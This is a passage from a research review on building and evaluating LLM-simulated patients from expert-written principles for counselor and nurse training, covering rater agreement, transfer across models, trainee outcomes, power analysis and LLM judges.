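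The high agreement on "Soothe" may come partly from how Chi and colleagues constructed the score. Raters judged three specific behaviors, such as describing the person's feelings as understandable, and decided whether each was present before rating how strong it was. Combining the three judgments into one score also averages out some noise. But with only 60 replies, the figures are imprecise, and the true value for "Endorse" could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

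Narrow questions can also produce agreement about simulated patients. In the pilot study *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), clinicians scored virtual patients on an established depression scale with a reliability of 0.90. But one clinician said that a patient's behavior was sometimes inconsistent, even though the facts were consistent. Clinicians can therefore agree closely about a patient's symptoms while it remains unclear whether the patient acts like a real person.

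A program could therefore replace "Is this patient authentic?" with questions such as whether the patient accepted the first suggestion or described a feeling before being asked. Experts would probably agree more about the answers, but they would still have to decide which answers they want. For example, the two raters agreed on what the shorter, less forthcoming patient did but still disagreed about that patient.

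### One rule, several readings

Experts who accept the same rule may interpret it differently, and so may the models that apply it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five open models, which judged whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules adapted from a constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent.

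The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. Entropy is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when one dissents from a yes-or-no verdict and 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from law. One was to tell every model how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, although which instructions helped depended on the rule. The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. The judges in this test were one model given twelve instructions for interpretation, so the result is weaker evidence about independent judges. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule only forbade promoting or condoning them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

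This is likely because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe does not oppose torture, so it could break the original rule if read strictly, but it satisfies the new one because it clearly does not promote torture. The new wording is easier to apply because it demands less. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. He and colleagues nevertheless caution that consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

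The same could happen to a counselor's principle. Raters could disagree about what counts as hesitation in "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation." "Do not accept encouragement immediately" is easier to check, but a patient who ignores the encouragement and changes the subject also complies. The trainee would miss the self-doubt that the counselor wanted to convey. Anyone who rewords a principle to make it clearer should therefore show its author some replies that the new version permits.

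### Ways to combine experts

The simplest arrangement is to keep one constitution per expert. This keeps each patient coherent, and no committee has to agree on the wording. However, trainees may learn one counselor's idiosyncrasies, especially if they meet only one or two patients. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before rating anything, so that others can interpret their scores. Experts who write principles could do the same, and also describe the kind of person they had in mind.

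A consensus list would remove variety along with personal oddities. Only three of Roleplay-doh's themes appeared in more than half of the patients: emotional detail, brevity and initial hesitation. A majority vote would give every patient those traits and lose the patients who only want to be heard. Simulated patients already vary too little. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients, including some built with Roleplay-doh, with people in crowdsourced and acted conversations about depression. The people's emotions varied more and were more often neutral, while the simulated patients' emotions tended to move uniformly from negative to positive.

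Consensus works better for identifying faults in simulated patients than for deciding their personalities. Few counselors would defend a simulated patient that keeps thanking them, and CARE-Bench gave all its patients a rule against it. Recorded conversations can settle some questions without requiring counselors to agree. Hoang and colleagues found that simulated patients wrote much longer messages than real people did, which supports the counselors who asked for shorter messages.

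Wording principles more narrowly is worth the effort under any arrangement, because it reveals disagreements that vague wording hides. For example, two counselors may both approve "Show reluctance" and only later discover that one meant staying silent and the other meant arguing.

Labelling patients by type is the most direct way to deal with contradictions. One patient could be labelled as looking for practical advice and another as wanting only to talk, each with the principles that fit. This would keep both the rule that 12 patients had and the opposite rule that three had. Raters could also judge whether someone who only wants to talk would behave this way, which is a clearer question than whether patients in general do.

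However, labeling a behavior in a prompt does not ensure that other people will recognize it. The simulated users in VERA-MH had instructions to disclose their distress to a low, moderate or high degree. When Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the degree of disclosure from the conversations, the clinicians' answers matched the instructions only 36.5 percent of the time, little better than guessing among three options. Their answers matched the intended level of suicide risk, out of four options, 71.6 percent of the time.

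On this evidence, the most promising approach is to use a set of labelled types, each with a constitution written by one expert, plus a short shared list of faults to avoid. Before trainees meet the patients, a few other experts should try to match unlabelled transcripts to the types. If they can't, the principles need revising. If they match the transcripts correctly but disagree about whether a type is useful for novices, the program should record both opinions and let the teacher choose, because an average score would hide the reason for the disagreement.

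## Using principles with other cases, models and trainees

Once an expert has written a constitution, a training program will want to reuse it for new patients, on newer models or with students in other professions. The ratings so far are little help in predicting whether that will work, because the principles were tested on one model, with the case the experts had in mind. The ratings also measure how realistic a patient seems to counselors, not whether trainees become better at counseling, which is what a program needs.

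### Giving one patient's rules to another

No published study seems to have had experts rate a simulated patient that combined one expert's principles with another expert's scenario. Louie and colleagues tested each counselor's principles only on that counselor's own case. PatientHub combines counselors' principles with unrelated patient profiles, but only one random principle at a time, so its scores provide little evidence about transfer.

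The principles give some idea of what would happen. The first three in this table come from the Roleplay-doh pilot, and the last comes from a patient in a psychotherapy course.

| Principle (paraphrased) | Original patient | Likely effect on a different patient |
|---|---|---|
| Limit replies to one to three sentences | Someone who is lonely after work | Suits most patients, but not one who rambles |
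| Doubt whether a suggestion is feasible before accepting it | Someone who feels abandoned after the holidays | Makes an eager patient too guarded |
| Show willingness to try a suggested activity, despite some hesitation | A student with social anxiety | Makes a guarded patient too easy to help |
| Show disappointment when the therapist reinforces a boundary | Adam, who has romantic feelings for his therapist | Does nothing unless the patient has tested a boundary |

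The rules about suggestions and activities both sound general and mention no details of anyone's life, but they conflict because the two counselors had different people in mind. The wording of a principle is therefore a poor guide to how widely it applies. The conversion step makes this worse because it is meant to generalize from a single exchange, so one person's habit can end up worded as a habit of patients in general.

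Some principles mix general instructions with details about a particular patient. One pilot counselor let the patient make up believable stories about the past, then described two possible childhoods, one with an absent father and one with a controlling mother. The counselor added that the patient does not see how such a past causes problems now. Permission to invent a past would suit almost any patient with a short scenario, but the two childhoods would not.

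Researchers have already reused some principles across simulated patients. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* includes the prompt for a 35-year-old man who feels alone after the holidays. Two of his eight principles match those that Louie and colleagues list for the same scenario. Three others match rules from two different counselors' patients: a limit of three sentences, permission to invent a past, and a ban on repeating emotion words. The permission leaves out the two childhoods, so whoever assembled the list sensibly kept only the general part. The researchers did not compare the simulated patient with and without the borrowed rules. CARE-Bench's researchers also did not separately test the rules that all their patients share.

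One study outside counseling did test whether an expert's principles help with new cases. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) built a tool that compiles a person's public writing and talks into a file of principles for an AI agent. He made files for four experts and asked the agent 16 new questions that required applying the principles. Its answers earned 94 to 100 percent of the available credit both with and without the files. This left so little room for improvement that the test could not show whether the principles helped. A test with simulated patients should leave more room, since a model without guidance tends to play the patient badly.

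Kassis also found that adding background material to a question can weaken a file's influence. When the agent answered short questions, four judge models correctly identified the expert whose file it was using in 78 percent of cases on average, compared with 25 percent by chance. After he added about 7,000 characters of background to each question, the figure fell to 55 percent. A principle that works with a five-sentence scenario might have less effect alongside a long case history.

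### Running a constitution on a different model

Principles that experts write while talking to a model are partly corrections of that model. Many of Roleplay-doh's counselors asked for brevity because GPT-4 wrote long replies, but another model's replies may be too short. In the revised PatientHub paper, Sabour and colleagues ran several simulators on the same 50 cases with the same AI therapist. Replies averaged 86 tokens from Patient-Ψ, which used GPT-4o, and 15 from the fine-tuned model Eeyore. A rule to keep replies short might improve Patient-Ψ but would be useless or harmful for Eeyore.

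*Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) tested how well small open models stay in role as simulated clients for German students learning to counsel online. The prompts contained no elicited principles. Instead, experts wrote seven client descriptions, drawing on e-mail counseling and public forum posts. One describes Lina, who has just stopped using cannabis but lives with a husband who still smokes it.

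The researchers assembled 164 test cases, each a conversation ending in a counselor's message for the model to answer. In 65 cases, the counselor asks about the client's life, sometimes about facts missing from the description. In 45, the counselor repeats a question or refers back to something the client said. The other 54 contain unexpected input, such as rudeness, unethical advice or a question about the world's longest river.

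Three people rated answers from Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model. Depending on the rater, 85 to 95 percent of the answers fitted the conversation well and 80 to 90 percent fitted the character well. Even an old, small model given only a description can therefore usually stay in role for one reply. Scenario-only patients in Roleplay-doh also scored high for staying in role.

But a client can stay in role and still be unconvincing. In one test, the counselor says that if the counseling doesn't help, the client should get out of the chat. The model, playing the client, answers, "Okay, thanks for the help." All the raters thought this reply lacked emotion. A counselor could turn that objection into a useful principle about how the client should react to rejection, but a constitution written to make GPT-4 less wordy would probably not fix the reply.

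GPT-4 rated the same answers much lower, judging only 70 percent coherent and 66 percent in character. It often marked the client down because the counselor had been rude or had asked something irrelevant. An LLM judge used to check whether a simulated patient still works on a new model could make the same mistake, particularly in the difficult exchanges that matter most for training.

Rudolph and colleagues then had three raters rank the answers of eight model versions. Vicuna ranked best and a model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked worst. Storing the weights of the two 8-billion-parameter models less precisely, which lets them run on cheaper computers, made little difference. Newer small models may do much better than any of these. Each test covered only one reply, so the results do not show how long a model can keep up a role.

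Researchers have also used Roleplay-doh's principles with newer models, but have not directly tested their effect there. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* used GPT-4o to play three of the patients that third-party counselors had rated most ready for training. Novice counselors gave them average authenticity ratings of 6.1 to 6.3 out of 7, so the patients evidently remained believable. But nobody rated scenario-only versions on GPT-4o. It might have played the patients nearly as well without the principles, or might have followed the principles more faithfully than GPT-4 did.

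The psychotherapy course moved the method from text to speech, with a voice version of GPT-4o. This required new instructions, such as one for "a worried tone like having a knot in the throat". Some existing principles would serve no purpose in speech, such as one pilot counselor's request that the patient use abbreviations like "lol" and others' requests for imperfect punctuation.

The facts of a case are easier to carry over than the patient's manner. Sabour and colleagues had a model convert 50 Patient-Ψ profiles into the format that Eeyore uses, and an automated check found no contradictions in 43 of them. Most of the discrepancies were small, such as calling a depression "mild to moderate" when the original described only a worsening low mood. A developer can find such errors by comparing the two texts, but a principle copied word for word to a new model can still produce different behavior,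 which shows up only in conversation.

CARE-Bench's Chinese-language comparison shows that the elicitation method also works with a different model. However, the psychologists wrote new principles while talking to that model, so the comparison does not show that a finished constitution would work equally well elsewhere.

### Nursing and other professions

Louie and colleagues propose using Roleplay-doh for teaching, coaching, conflict resolution and negotiation, arguing that none of its technical components are specific to mental health. That is true of the basic loop, which ConstitutionMaker had already used for vacation and meal planners, but the prompts contain assumptions from counseling. The worked example for turning comments into principles features a patient who doubts praise, and the adherence check includes an instruction to show feelings indirectly. That instruction might not suit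 a simulated parent who is furious about a child's grade and says so. A team adapting the tool for teachers would have to rewrite these prompts first.

Rules from experts already cover more than one kind of mental-health work. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* describes a system called PUPPET, which uses expert-defined rules to control how a patient's mental state changes in cognitive behavioral therapy, motivational interviewing and crisis-hotline calls. Redgate and colleagues' guidelines for medical interviews are less relevant because they advised the doctor rather than the patient.

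The most detailed example from another profession is for nurses. *Adaptive-VP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to help nurses in South Korea practise with difficult patients. The researchers took four types of patient from the nursing literature: overdependent, authoritative, threatening and uncooperative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two cases of each type, each with a medical history and a style of speaking.

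Ten practicing nurses then reviewed the eight cases and rated them 3.81 out of 5 for realism. One objected that patients "often complain about hospital food, but rarely become violent over it". The researchers replaced that case with one about a patient who becomes aggressive when the hospital reschedules an examination. The nurse's knowledge improved only that case. An elicitation tool might have turned the objection into a principle about what does and does not provoke patients, which could help with later cases.

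During a conversation, the system scores the nurse's communication from 0 to 5 and adjusts the patient accordingly. Three copies of the model judge the nurse's words from the viewpoints of a nursing professor, a communication trainer and a clinical psychologist, and a behavior counts only if all three agree it is present.

| What the nurse does | Points |
|---|---|
| Speaks calmly and clearly | +1 |
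| Shows enough empathy | +1 |
| Claims empathy too soon, denies the patient's beliefs or gives a dismissive order | −1 |
| Gives the patient a choice | +1 |
| Sets a limit on the patient's behavior | +1 |
| Works toward a solution or another way of seeing the problem | +1 |

A nurse who offers an angry patient a choice calmly, clearly and with enough empathy scores 3. Higher scores make the patient more cooperative and lower scores make the patient more resistant or confrontational, so the whole system in effect applies one large conditional principle based on how well the nurse communicates. A final check sends a reply back for revision if it is too hostile for a trainee or does not fit the patient's profile.

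The researchers randomly assigned 28 experienced nurses to talk with either adaptive patients or static ones with the same profiles. Nurses gave the adaptive patients higher ratings for staying in role (p = 0.043) and for realistic conversation (p = 0.008). Each nurse met only one version, so it was harder for them to guess which one the researchers favored. One nurse who met the static patients complained, "If my responses are efficient, the patient should calm down, but they don't."

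The result supports using conditional rules in another profession, but these rules came from nursing literature and the researchers' scoring system, so it does not show that principles elicited from nurses would have the same benefit. It also suggests that counselors' principles would need changes before being used in nursing. Roleplay-doh's counselors often wanted a patient to hold back longer, whereas this nurse wanted good communication to have a visible effect.

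### What novice counselors learned

Lee and colleagues measured realism rather than learning because they assumed that simulation training needs realistic dialogue to be effective. But trainees may not learn the right lesson from a realistic simulated patient. *EmoPatient* (2026), which presents a simulator for palliative-care conversations, cites earlier studies in which practice with language-model patients improved clinical decision-making, a different skill from responding well to someone in distress.

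*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* examines counseling skills directly. The researchers recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with some background in psychology, counseling, social work or nursing but less than a year of counseling-related experience. Each attended one 75-minute online session. After a short tutorial, they talked for ten minutes with the man who was alone after the holidays, practised for twenty minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again, and then talked for ten minutes with a young adult who had low self-esteem.

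The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups, which differed only in the middle conversation. One group practised without feedback, while the other could read feedback on each of their messages. This feedback came from a Llama model trained on experts' annotations. It pointed out strengths and weaknesses and could suggest a different reply.

Automatic classifiers then labeled the participants' messages in the first and last conversations. The table shows how the percentage of messages with each feature changed. The number in brackets is Cohen's d, the change divided by a measure of how much it varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

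| Messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15.0 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Suggestions that needed improvement | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

A reflection is a remark that returns to the client something the client has expressed. The researchers conclude that practice with feedback improved reflections and questions, while practice alone improved neither and made empathy worse.

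The evidence on empathy is the strongest. The study planned 21 comparisons and used a standard correction to limit false positives. Going by the published p-values, the fall in empathy and the difference between the groups both remain significant at the 5 percent level after this correction. The gains in questions (p = 0.018) and reflections (p = 0.034) do not, and the groups did not differ clearly in how much either skill changed. The classifiers also made a fair number of errors, and the researchers had used some of the participants' messages to tune them.

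Everyone met the three patients in the same order, so a change between the first and last conversations may partly reflect differences between the patients. The researchers note that the last patient was less emotionally forthcoming, which may have led participants to ask for information instead of showing empathy. This could have exaggerated the drop in the group that only practised. It cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because both met the same last patient.

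The researchers' other explanation is that the principles shaped what participants learned. The patients had instructions to resist suggestions, and both groups made fewer poor suggestions. But no principle made the patients respond differently to empathy, so participants without feedback had no sign that it was worth the effort. If this is right, trainees learn from whatever behavior the constitution makes the patient react to, and a missing principle can also affect what they learn. The experts who rated these patients as ready for training could have missed the gap, because a patient who ignores empathy can still seem authentic in a single conversation.

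The patient's resistance also bothered some participants. One thought the patient kept refusing every suggestion, whereas most real people would falsely promise to try an idea "just to get you to shut up". But another welcomed the stubbornness as good preparation for resistant patients.

Participants judged their own progress poorly. In the group that only practised, confidence in listening, questioning and reflecting rose by 0.36 points on a 0-to-7 scale, while measured empathy fell. In the same group, 48 percent said they had used suggestions well in the last conversation, compared with 14 percent of those who had received feedback.

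### Practice in a psychotherapy course

The micro-randomized trial followed 25 graduate students for five weeks of a psychotherapy course. They talked aloud with simulated patients, some of whom had a rule to respond hesitantly to encouragement or suggested solutions. After every practice session, the system randomly chose one of four review activities. Each student's results could therefore contribute to several comparisons, unlike in an ordinary trial, where each student stays in one group. The activities differed in whether students received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular remarks.

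After the review, students rated how much they had learned on a 7-point scale. Those who reflected on the whole session without feedback gave an estimated average rating of 4.61. Feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks raised this by 1.29 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). Feedback with reflection on the whole session made almost no difference (+0.05). Reflection on particular remarks without feedback gave a somewhat lower rating (−0.55), but that estimate was very uncertain.

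Students rated only 91 of their 171 practice sessions. A software fault also hid the reflection questions in about half of the cases where students should have reflected on the whole session, which weakens the baseline. When the researchers included those cases, the best combination was still 1.00 point ahead.

Students' sense of having learned again did not match their measured performance. In the session after the activity that students rated highest, the share of their remarks that a classifier counted as strong questions fell by about 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying other techniques, since the course had moved beyond basic listening skills. The classifier could not recognize those techniques, so the fall may not mean the students became worse therapists.

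Neither study isolates the effect of principles, because no group practised with scenario-only patients. The first randomized feedback during practice, and the second randomized what students did afterwards. A scenario-only patient might have taught the novices just as much, or might have accepted their poor suggestions and encouraged more of them. The drop in empathy also raises the possibility that two constitutions could look equally realistic to experts but teach different habits. In the course, Katrina's principles include opening up gradually if the therapist shows empathy and patience, the kind of response the novices' patients lacked. The trial did not compare what students learned from her with what they learned from patients without such a rule.

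## Designing a test of expert principles

Past studies compared expert principles with little more than a bare scenario, so length, effort and the adherence check could each explain part of the gain. A better test would compare the principles with stronger alternatives, finalize the principles before anyone rates the patient, and use raters who did not help write them.

### Five prompts, with and without the check

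Each case in the test has five prompts.

| Prompt | How the team makes it | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | An expert describes a remembered case in about five sentences | The patient was already realistic |
| Longer scenario | The same expert adds facts until the prompt is as long as the one with principles | Any extra text, or any extra time from the expert, would help |
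| Generic principles | A language model that has not seen the case writes the same number of rules for realistic patients | Any sensible rules would help |
| Author's principles | The expert reacts to the patient's replies, and a model turns the reactions into rules | None (this is the method being tested) |
| Colleague's principles | A second expert does the same after reading only the scenario | Any expert would do, even one who never met the person |

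The team runs each prompt with and without the adherence check, producing ten versions of each patient. Even without principles to enforce, the check tests whether the reply fits the conversation, adds its own questions and discourages the patient from naming feelings. Running it on the scenario alone therefore shows how much the researchers' own instructions contribute.

The longer scenario has to contain facts, not reactions. It can include "Her sister stopped calling in March", but not "She changes the subject when asked about her sister", because describing her reaction effectively states a principle. Someone outside the team should screen the scenario for such descriptions.

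Reply length must be handled separately, because short replies may explain part of the earlier gains and also reveal to raters which version they are reading. Hoang and colleagues found that people in their reference conversations averaged 18 words per message, while simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319. The simplest solution is to remove length rules from the constitutions and put the same limit, say 40 words, in all ten versions. The main result would then understate the experts' contribution, since brevity was one of the things they asked for. A small side comparison of the bare scenario with and without the limit would show the effect of brevity.

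The comparisons between prompts matter more than any single score. If the author's principles score 0.30 points higher than the bare scenario and generic principles score 0.25 higher, a training program probably doesn't need the counselor's time. If the author's principles score well above a colleague's, having met the person helps in writing them.

### Authors, cases and conversations

In Roleplay-doh, each counselor created one patient, so a good result could reflect a skilled author or an easy case. In the proposed test, sixty experts each describe one case, write principles for it, and then write principles for one colleague's case. Two experts therefore write principles for every case, which helps to separate the effect of the author's skill from the effect of the case. Half of the experts write the longer scenario before their principles and half write it afterwards, so that practice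 and fatigue don't favor either.

The constitutions are then final. Raters must see only new conversations, with no rewinding and no discarded replies. The team can use an AI therapist to keep the other side of the conversation constant. For PatientAct, Sabour and colleagues had every system talk for 15 turns with the same therapist, which they told not to teach techniques or push for a resolution. But if the therapist never praises the patient, a rule about praise won't be triggered. The AI therapist should therefore make a few planned moves in every session, such as a hasty compliment, a premature suggestion and a sincere expression of empathy.

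Every session also needs the same maximum length, such as the 16 exchanges in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*. A patient may still leave early. When Sabour and colleagues paired simulated patients with a dismissive therapist in PatientHub, one simulator ended its sessions after an average of 5.1 turns out of 15. Leaving a bad therapist is realistic, so the team should allow it and report how often it happens in each version.

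Another sixty counselors, who have written no principles and never used the elicitation tool, rate the transcripts. Each reads thirty in random order, all from different cases, so no one sees two versions of the same person. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) call this kind of arrangement counterbalanced in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. The raters don't know which version they are reading or who wrote the case. At the end, they guess which transcripts came from prompts with expert principles and give their reasons. Raters may guess better than chance because they attribute the best patients to experts, so accurate guesses don't prove that the blinding failed, but a reason such as "the replies were shorter" would be a warning that it had.

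Some counselors should also interview the patients themselves, because a reader may not notice how hard a patient is to talk to.

### The model behind Roleplay-doh's ratings

In symbols, the mixed-effects model that Louie and colleagues fitted to their third-party ratings is

y = μ + βT + γ꜀ + uᵣ + ε.

As before, T marks the version with principles and β is the average gain. The term γ꜀ is a separate constant for each of the 25 creators, uᵣ is the strictness of rater r, and ε is the remainder of the rating y.

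Treatment and creator are *fixed effects*, meaning that the model estimates a value for each treatment and each creator but estimates nothing about creators outside the study. Rater is a *random effect*, meaning that the model treats the five raters as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much raters in that population vary in strictness.

The researchers planned to use five raters, aiming for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.52 points. They chose this number by fitting the model to early data, in which two people had rated the patients made by 17 creators, and then simulating the study 300 times for each number of raters from two to six.

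The observed gains were smaller than the planned 0.52, ranging from 0.09 to 0.49. For an 80 percent chance of reaching significance, a true gain must be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical error of the estimate. The plan therefore implies a standard error of about 0.52 / 2.8, or 0.19. The next table uses that figure to show how likely the study was to detect gains of the size it observed. The number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many raters.

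| Measure | Observed gain | Chance of detecting a true gain of this size | Approximate raters needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembled a typical case | 0.49 | 75% | 6 |
| Ready for use in training | 0.39 | 56% | 9 |
| Would recommend to novices | 0.38 | 53% | 9 |
| Authentic | 0.31 | 39% | 14 |
| Challenged the counselor | 0.22 | 22% | 28 |
| Stayed in role | 0.09 | 8% | 167 |

These chances are somewhat too low. The gain of 0.31 in authenticity was significant, which requires a standard error below 0.16, so those ratings were less noisy than assumed in the plan. But the study still had little chance of detecting a gain of 0.09, and a new study should not be planned around a gain of half a point.

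### Why both raters and cases need to be a sample

The table also assumes that every rater and every case benefits equally from principles. A training program will have different teachers and different patients, so it needs to know whether the gain would appear again with a new set of each. Judd and colleagues show how to build this into the model by letting the gain itself vary:

y = μ + (β + g꜀ + hᵣ)T + γ꜀ + uᵣ + ε,

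where g꜀ is how far the gain for case c differs from the average and hᵣ does the same for rater r. Cases are now a random effect too. In the statistical language R, the model is `rating ~ T + (T | case) + (T | rater)`.

For a balanced study, the standard error of the average gain is then

SE = √(σ_h²/R + σ_g²/C + 2σ²/n),

where R is the number of raters, C the number of cases and n the number of ratings for each prompt. The terms σ_h² and σ_g² are the variances of the gain between raters and between cases, and σ² is the leftover variance of a single rating. Adding raters shrinks the first term but leaves the second untouched.

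Nobody has published σ_h and σ_g for simulated patients. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.5 points, and σ² is 2, which is close to what Roleplay-doh's power analysis implies. The table shows the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.30 points.

| Raters | Cases | Ratings per prompt | Standard error | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0.27 | 20% |
| 5 | 180 | 900 | 0.19 | 34% |
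| 60 | 15 | 900 | 0.15 | 49% |
| 60 | 60 | 900 | 0.11 | 81% |

The last three rows use the same number of ratings but spread them differently. With only fifteen cases, the chance cannot exceed 64 percent, however many raters there are. The rows with five raters overstate the chance, because five people are too few to estimate σ_h well.

Ignoring this variation also produces false positives. Under the same assumptions, if principles made no difference on average, analyzing a study of five raters and 25 cases with the simpler model would give a significant result nearly one time in five, rather than the intended one in twenty.

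Studies of other kinds of ratings support using many raters. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated a study of 100 documents with three judgments per summary and varied only the total number of annotators, from 3 to 75. Fewer annotators meant less statistical power. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of raters for one dataset from 40 to 100. Giving separate groups of raters separate batches of items also added variance, so the sixty counselors should receive overlapping sets of cases.

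Running all ten versions at this size would be expensive, so the test should start by comparing two prompts, the author's principles and the longer scenario. Half of the conversations with each prompt use the adherence check. Sixty raters each read thirty transcripts, which gives the 900 ratings per prompt in the table's last row. If a transcript takes six minutes to rate and each author works for two hours, the total is 300 hours, or $7,500 at $25 an hour, the minimum that Louie and colleagues paid. The same ratings also measure the average effect of the check. They measure much less precisely whether the check helps more when there are principles to enforce, because detecting such a difference takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an average effect of the same size.

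If the author's principles win, the team can run a second round to test the generic principles and the colleague's principles. Including the author's principles again lets the same raters make every comparison.

The 81 percent figure depends on guesses about the three variances, so a pilot should estimate them first. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes how to plan a study from such estimates. The method is to simulate the study 200 times for each combination of number of raters, number of items and size of gain, letting the gain vary between raters and between items, and to count how often the analysis detects the gain.

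### What to measure

The main outcome can be authenticity, rated on the usual 7-point scale so that the results are comparable with earlier ones. The team should specify this outcome and the main comparison in advance, and treat everything else as secondary. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* uses a form that combines similar ratings with five yes/no flags for specific errors, which help the team see what to fix.

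In a harder test, counselors would try to tell simulated sessions from human ones. Hoang and colleagues came close by asking 20 mental-health professionals which of two conversations better reflected a real patient, but both conversations were simulated. The test should include human transcripts and count both how often raters mistake simulated sessions for human ones and how often they do the reverse. A rater who calls 70 percent of the simulated sessions simulated has shown little ability to tell the two apart if she also calls 60 percent of the human ones simulated. Since real counseling transcripts are rarely available, the human sessions will probably involve trained role-players, and the test will show only whether the model can pass for one of them.

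The team should also measure how often each version follows the author's principles, including the versions that never received them. If a patient with only a scenario already hesitates after most compliments, the rule about compliments adds little. For each conditional rule, this means measuring how often the behavior appears when the condition holds and when it doesn't. A patient who hesitates after 90 percent of compliments and 80 percent of ordinary questions has not learned the rule. The results would also show whether the patients who follow their principles most closely are the ones raters find most authentic.

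The most important outcome is whether trainees improve, and ratings of the patient don't measure this. In Wang and colleagues' study of Patient-Ψ, 20 practitioners and 13 social-work students thought it would teach skills better than plain GPT-4. The researchers note that these improvements were only perceived and call for randomized trials. In such a trial, novices would practise with simulated patients based on either the longer scenario or the author's principles, then talk to a new patient, ideally a human actor. Raters who don't know which group each novice was in would score this conversation.

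Each group needs about 15.7/d² people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardized difference d between two groups. A medium difference of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and a small one of 0.2 requires about 390. The randomized study of novice counselors had 94 people in total, enough to detect a difference of about 0.58. A trial of principles will need to be larger, because the difference between two sets of patients will probably be smaller than the difference between practice with and without feedback. Each group should also meet several patients, or the result may depend on one good constitution.

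### When a language model can replace the raters

An LLM judge could rate thousands of transcripts for the price of a few hours of a counselor's time, but whether a team can trust its ratings depends on the question being asked.

Language models used as judges do well on factual questions. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a conversation with a simulated patient and asked it which of five options matched the situation, belief or behavior in the patient's profile. It was right 84 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the item. But GPT-4 reversed the experts' ranking on realism. It gave Patient-Ψ an average of 3.53 out of 5 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06, while the experts gave it 4.10. GPT-5.4, the much newer model that preferred a stripped-down version of PatientAct, had rank correlations with the human raters of only 0.09 to 0.37 across five qualities.

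The largest comparison evaluated replies from people and models giving support, not simulated patients. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had three experts and four LLM judges score ten replies to each of 1,000 messages. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the models that wrote the replies matched the experts' ranking (1 is a perfect match), and how far the judges' average scores differed from the experts' on a 5-point scale.

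| Quality | Consistency of ranking | Judges' average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The consistency figures come from averages over all 1,000 messages, so they show that a judge can rank whole systems on guidance, not that it can score a single reply. On individual replies, the judges' guidance scores were typically off by about a point. The empathy ranking is also less certain than it looks, because the study compared only nine models at a time and the confidence intervals are wide.

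A judge that inflates scores distorts a comparison between prompts only if it inflates one version more than the other. If it adds 0.8 points to every patient, the difference between the versions stays the same. But suppose that counselors give the patient prompted with the longer scenario 5.0 and the patient prompted with the principles 5.3. A judge that adds 0.8 to the first patient, who is fluent, but only 0.3 to the second, who is hesitant, would report 5.8 and 5.6, so the principles would appear to lower the score rather than raise it. The reversal in the Patient-Ψ study suggests that this can happen.

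Some recent results are better. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026), four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rated how well simulated patients sought information in 40 cases. Their ratings of overall quality had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 with the average ratings of three nursing experts. With only 40 cases, the true value of the lowest correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Useful questions are also easier to recognize in a transcript than believable reluctance. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) used models to score the trainee instead of the patient. Over 49 sessions, GPT-4o mini came closest to human supervisors' ratings of how faithfully the trainee followed the therapy, so a judge may also be useful for measuring trainees' skill.

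Agreement with experts means little if the experts disagree among themselves. In *DischargeBench*, the judge's ranking of conversations had a correlation of 0.28 with a physician's, while two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.21. The judge agreed with a physician no worse than another physician did, but neither the judge nor the physicians ranked the conversations reliably.

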